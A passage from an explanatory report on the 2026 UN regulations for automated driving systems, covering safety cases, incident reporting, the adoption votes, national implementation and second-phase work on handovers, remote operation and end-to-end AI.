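These reports may omit dangerous stops. A manufacturer must report when its ADS fails to reach a necessary mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that this does not cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. If another car then hits the stopped vehicle, the collision may be reportable. The working group postponed deciding how to treat stopping places that contribute to a collision. Until it decides,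 authorities could miss a pattern of unsafe stops that have not yet caused harm.

### AI that learns in the vehicle

Many driving systems use machine learning. Manufacturers usually train the software before installing it, but a vehicle could in principle keep learning on the road and change how it drives. An authority that had assessed the original software would then know less and less about the system in use.

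Sandhu and colleagues call this rule a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" in their heading, but their explanation says the framework "assumes" the software will not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. If this is only an assumption, the rules were written for software that does not learn this way, but they do not necessarily ban software that does.

The drafting history supports the explanation more than the heading. GlobalAutoRegs lists a working group paper titled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence", and a statement is weaker than a ban. The difference may be small for type approval, because a manufacturer whose cars changed their own driving would struggle to show that its tests and safety case still applied. On either reading, manufacturers can train AI in advance and improve it through software updates, for which they need their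 own processes. The working group has postponed possible rules for end-to-end AI, in which a single model handles the whole driving task, until its next phase.

### Evidence and audits instead of fixed limits

The rules rely on a safety case, in which the manufacturer has to look for the dangers of its own system and explain how it has dealt with them. One reason not to rely on a list of tests with pass marks, as many vehicle standards do, is that the systems vary. A delivery vehicle on a fixed route and a private car on a motorway face different dangers, and their manufacturers may use different sensors. Sidley noted that the GTR mandates no specific technology. A fixed set of tests would also cover only a small part of what happens on the road, and manufacturers could tune their software to pass it.

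The drawback is that nobody knows exactly when the manufacturer has done enough. The draft required safety cases to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations but did not say how many scenarios were sufficient. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned of an "infinite test space". It had the same concern about behavioural competencies, the driving skills that an ADS must demonstrate, because the draft did not define a pass or a fail. This is also a legal problem in the US, where federal vehicle standards must be objective.

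Much therefore depends on the assessor's expertise. The Alliance wrote that no jurisdiction had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisaged, but it offered no survey of authorities and had an interest in avoiding reviews before vehicles go on sale. Still, an assessor needs to understand machine learning, simulation and traffic to notice what a well-written safety case has left out, and the manufacturer will usually know its system better than the assessor does.

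Consumer Reports also wanted objective criteria for the human-driver benchmark, but it took the opposite view from the Alliance on reviews. It argued that without a meaningful independent evaluation, the safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicles are safe enough. Consumer Reports has the stronger argument as long as there are few fixed limits. A country that adopted the safety case but dropped the review before deployment would have to wait for crashes and reports from the road to find out that a manufacturer's argument was wrong.

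The rules could include some fixed limits without giving up the safety case. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect and respond to things on the road as well as a human driver. Such a test could set a minimum for one ability while the safety case covered the rest, though the survey doesn't show that a reliable test exists.

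Research for the second phase suggests that some aspects of driving safety are measurable. In October 2026, the European Commission presented an analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It tested how well simple measures distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. These measures could help authorities spot risky driving before anyone is hurt. Setting a pass mark would be harder, because a gap that is safe on a dry motorway may be too short on ice.

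## Adoption, national application and the second phase, June to December 2026

Governments voted on the two texts separately on 24 June 2026. Under the 1998 Agreement, twelve parties established the GTR by consensus, according to GlobalAutoRegs: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

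The vote on the UN Regulation was unanimous, and more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), an AFP story. A UN Regulation needs only a qualified majority of the parties present and voting, while a GTR needs consensus, as the Council of the EU explains. China or the United States could therefore have blocked the GTR by voting against it, but neither had a vote on the UN Regulation.

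### Six months to object

Under the United Nations notice of 30 July, the draft becomes a UN Regulation after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object, which is unlikely because nobody voted against the text in June. The Regulation will not apply in a country that objects. A party can also accept the text but give notice that it will not apply it from the start. Some parties to the treaty may therefore not have to recognise an ADS approval.

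The six months from the notice end on 30 January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a WP.29 status report of 17 November gives the date as 28 January, six months after the Secretary-General received the text. For the UN Regulation, the notice contradicts a June report by UN News that the rules would take effect in roughly one month. François Guichard, GRVA's secretary, expected entry into force in January and told AFP that a few manufacturers "are already in the starting blocks".

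### Adapting older rules

A car with an approved ADS can still fail older regulations that were written for cars with human drivers. On the day of the vote, the committee of the 1958 Agreement also adopted 92 amendments to address this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). They clarify how the older rules apply to vehicles with an ADS, including those without a steering wheel or pedals.

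The amendments affect 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The expert groups that drafted them settled questions such as how to put a vehicle into a test mode and what role its users have. They left some work on crash protection and electromagnetic compatibility unfinished, and they thought urban shuttles and delivery robots might one day need their own vehicle categories.

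Another open item is the ADS marker lamp, which would show other road users that the system is driving. Under a draft that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the lamps would switch on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. A car might therefore have to switch its lamps on or off when it crosses a border. Japan wanted to finish the draft without delay, while the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the lamps' turquoise colour.

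Regulation No. 185 may also affect how authorities test ordinary cars. The United Kingdom and the Commission used it as the basis for a proposal to let manufacturers replace some physical tests under other regulations with virtual ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Governments and industry still disagree about safety margins and the qualifications authorities and test organisations would need.

### Reactions to the vote

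OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and suppliers, welcomed both texts and called their technical provisions fully harmonised. They expected the rules under development in China, the United States and Canada to support worldwide convergence. Richard Damm, GRVA's chair, denied that agreement among so many governments had weakened the requirements, telling AFP, "This regulation is not a compromise on safety."

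The international motoring federation FIA was more cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) quotes the federation's advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, as calling the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. He wanted regulators to watch how the vehicles perform on the road and adjust the rules as evidence comes in.

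Much of Ammirati's statement concerned the people in the car. Many drivers already confuse driver assistance with self-driving, which can lead them to pay too little attention or to switch off a useful system. He warned against underestimating what the rules require of a fallback user, and said the user should not bear responsibility while the ADS is driving. The UN texts require manufacturers to explain their systems to users, but national law determines who is liable after a crash.

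### What the main parties are doing

Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by The Straits Times. The agency forecast between 700,000 and three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. Regulation No. 185 will not apply to the existing fleets in either country, so the effect of the UN rules on those fleets depends on what the two governments write into national law.

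#### The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom

The Regulation will enter into force automatically for the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom unless they object or opt out. According to a Council decision published on EUR-Lex, the UN Regulations on the agenda in March 2026 would bind the Union and influence its type-approval law. The same should hold for Regulation No. 185. In a law firm's forecast, Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to incorporate it "shortly". Carmakers would then have to comply to sell vehicles of Level 3 and above there.

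The forecast does not cover the future of the EU's own Regulation 2022/1426. The EU and UN rules both apply to robotaxis, so if the EU keeps its own law, it will need to clarify which approval a robotaxi company must obtain. Regulation No. 185 also fills the gap that the EU law left for privately owned cars.

Trials of the United Kingdom's first automated passenger services were due to start later in 2026. The University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) reports that Siddartha Khastgir, a professor whose research group contributed to the UN rules, expected the country to be among the first to put them into practice. Regulation No. 185 will not yet be in force when the 2026 trials begin, so they cannot depend on approvals under it. Japan has concentrated on the next phase of the UN work, where it wants to address end-to-end AI.

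#### China, Canada and the United States

China is preparing a mandatory national standard that builds on the GTR. In June 2026 its industry ministry said the standard would set more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and strengthen user training to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standard had been drafted and was going through approval, according to China.org.cn's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026).

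The Chinese standard also adds standardised test scenarios, which the GTR largely lacks. These could help authorities compare vehicles and help manufacturers know which tests they must pass. But a company that has prepared a safety case for Europe may have to run separate tests for China.

Canada consulted on the draft GTR in spring 2026 but has not yet changed its law. Transport Canada asked whether the draft was effective and flexible, how it would affect innovation and whether it conflicted with existing legislation. It also asked whether Canadian driving conditions posed risks that the draft did not address. Sandhu and colleagues expect Transport Canada to put all or part of the GTR into new or amended vehicle safety standards in the coming years. The provinces and territories would have to deal with licensing, insurance, liability and traffic law.

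In the United States, NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance on ADS. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The agency intends to publish draft chapters on individual topics and later combine them. The chapters may cover safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions.

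Many of these topics also appear in the GTR, so the guidance could bring parts of the GTR into American practice. Guidance also avoids the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's main legal objection, because guidance does not have to be as objective and measurable as a federal safety standard. But a manufacturer can ignore it without breaking the law. The docket is separate from the rulemaking process that the United States must follow under the 1998 Agreement after voting for the GTR.

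Of these three countries, China was the closest to binding rules in mid-2026. Canada and the United States were still collecting views, and the June vote created no new legal duties for manufacturers there.

### The second phase

The ADS working group received another three-year mandate. Its request for authorisation provides for at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GRVA is due to receive draft proposals by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The group discussed its programme in Sydney from 6 to 9 October 2026 and plans to start the first meeting of the new phase in The Hague on 7 December.

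The guidance document is on a later schedule than the rules it explains. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its adoption was previously planned for November 2026. Some governments wanted to finish it early, while others feared that changing the agreed schedule would disrupt their national consultations. In September GRVA sent the text to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). If the Regulation takes effect in January, authorities may receive their first applications while the guidance is still a draft.

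Some of the new work fixes flaws in the texts. The United Kingdom listed about twenty, including undefined terms, wrong cross-references and missing provisions for reactivating an ADS after a fault clears. The European Commission proposed measurable criteria for reportable occurrences, indicators that reveal risky driving before a crash, confidentiality rules for shared reports and recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet.

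A paper by the United Kingdom and its approval authority, the VCA, considers whether suppliers could apply for separate approval of an ADS, as they already can for tyres and lights. A supplier could then sell one system to several carmakers without a full new assessment for each vehicle type. But an ADS depends on the vehicle's brakes and on the position of its sensors, so the requirements are hard to divide. A supplier might also withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear which company is legally responsible. The paper suggests shared requirements for safety management and validation in actual vehicles.

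#### Handing control back to a person

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council brought proposals to Sydney for regulating handovers. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the proposals would cover the whole process, from the first warning to a possible failure.

Suppose someone is watching a film on the car's screen while an ADS drives on a motorway, and the system will soon reach the end of its operational design domain. The ADS could tell the user to get ready, and this notice would not count as the start of the handover. The current text does not clearly define when a handover begins, so an early warning might start the procedure too soon.

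Once the handover began, the car would stop the film. The rule would cover only activities that the vehicle provides and permits because the ADS is driving, so music and navigation could continue. The ADS would have to signal the handover in more than one way, for example with sound and light.

The ADS would keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover was complete. It would gradually reduce its steering and braking as the user took over, and could increase them again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. To count as ready, the user would have to be in a position to operate the controls, look at the relevant areas and respond appropriately to the transition. This is a better test than whether the user is touching the steering wheel, because people can do that without paying attention to the road.

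If time ran out and the ADS had to fall back to a mitigated risk condition, it would also have to tell the user promptly that the handover had ended and why. If the user had asked to drive, the ADS could instead resume driving, which would avoid an unnecessary stop. In a vehicle that needs no fallback user, the ADS would begin a handover only if it determined that the person was available to drive. The proposers feared that manufacturers could misread the current text as requiring a handover whenever someone asks for one.

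The gradual transfer is the most difficult part because, although it prevents a sudden loss of steering or braking, the person and the ADS both influence the vehicle for a short time. If the ADS increases its control while the person is swerving around something the sensors missed, it could make the situation worse. After a crash, investigators would need detailed records to establish what the person and the ADS were each controlling.

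GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Hague agenda also includes transitions from an ADS to driver assistance. Germany and the United Kingdom had raised the subject a year earlier.

#### People in the control room

To fill the gaps in the Regulation's vocabulary for remote functions, the United Kingdom divided them into four categories in a paper for the Sydney meeting:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
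| Remote termination | Someone disables ADS features, which stay off until the order is withdrawn |
| Remote fleet management | Staff observe vehicles but do not perform the driving task |
| Remote assistance | Staff give the ADS information while it continues to drive |
| Remote driving | A person elsewhere performs the driving task |

The boundary between assistance and driving matters because an ADS is, by definition, able to perform the entire driving task. If a robotaxi stops behind a broken-down lorry and an employee tells it that it may pass on the left, the ADS still has to check for traffic and steer. If the employee steers, a human is driving, and evidence about the ADS is of little use in judging the safety of that manoeuvre. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as when an employee draws a path for the vehicle to follow.

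The United Kingdom suggested that the group first agree on the categories and definitions, then add them to the rules without new requirements. New requirements could follow, for example on how an ADS must behave when expected remote support is unavailable. This can happen if the mobile network fails or too many vehicles request help at once. If hundreds of robotaxis stop at the same time, they could block ambulances. This order of work makes agreement easier, because governments can settle the vocabulary before they argue about staffing or response times. But operators may rely on remote assistance every day before any specific rules for it exist.

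#### End-to-end AI

Many driving systems divide the work among software modules. One module detects a cyclist, another predicts where the cyclist will go, and a third plans the car's path. An end-to-end system replaces these modules with a single AI model. Japan's paper for Sydney says this approach lets vehicles respond more flexibly to traffic and lowers costs, because the vehicles depend less on high-definition maps.

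Japan also described the drawbacks. Authorities and engineers have limited insight into how the model reaches a decision, its results can be difficult to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. With separate modules, investigators can check whether the car failed to detect the cyclist or detected the cyclist and planned badly, but a single model may not provide an intermediate result that lets them tell.

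The adopted rules do not exclude end-to-end systems, since they prescribe no particular technology. A manufacturer can support its safety case with simulations and road tests that show how the vehicle behaves, even if nobody can fully explain the model. The lack of an explanation becomes a more serious problem when the system fails, because the root cause analysis that SAE International proposed for test collisions could be hard to complete for an end-to-end system. The manufacturer may be able to retrain the model and show that it now avoids the same collision, but be unable to explain why it failed or tell whether the retraining made it worse in other situations.

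Japan wants the group to identify the main issues, discuss them, consider whether end-to-end systems need rules of their own, and only then amend the texts. It did not propose specific requirements. This caution is reasonable, because a requirement to explain every decision could rule out end-to-end systems, and judging them only by test results could miss rare failures. The subject is on the agenda for The Hague. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate WP.29 group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles, with definitions and a list of uses, and plans to submit it in June 2027.
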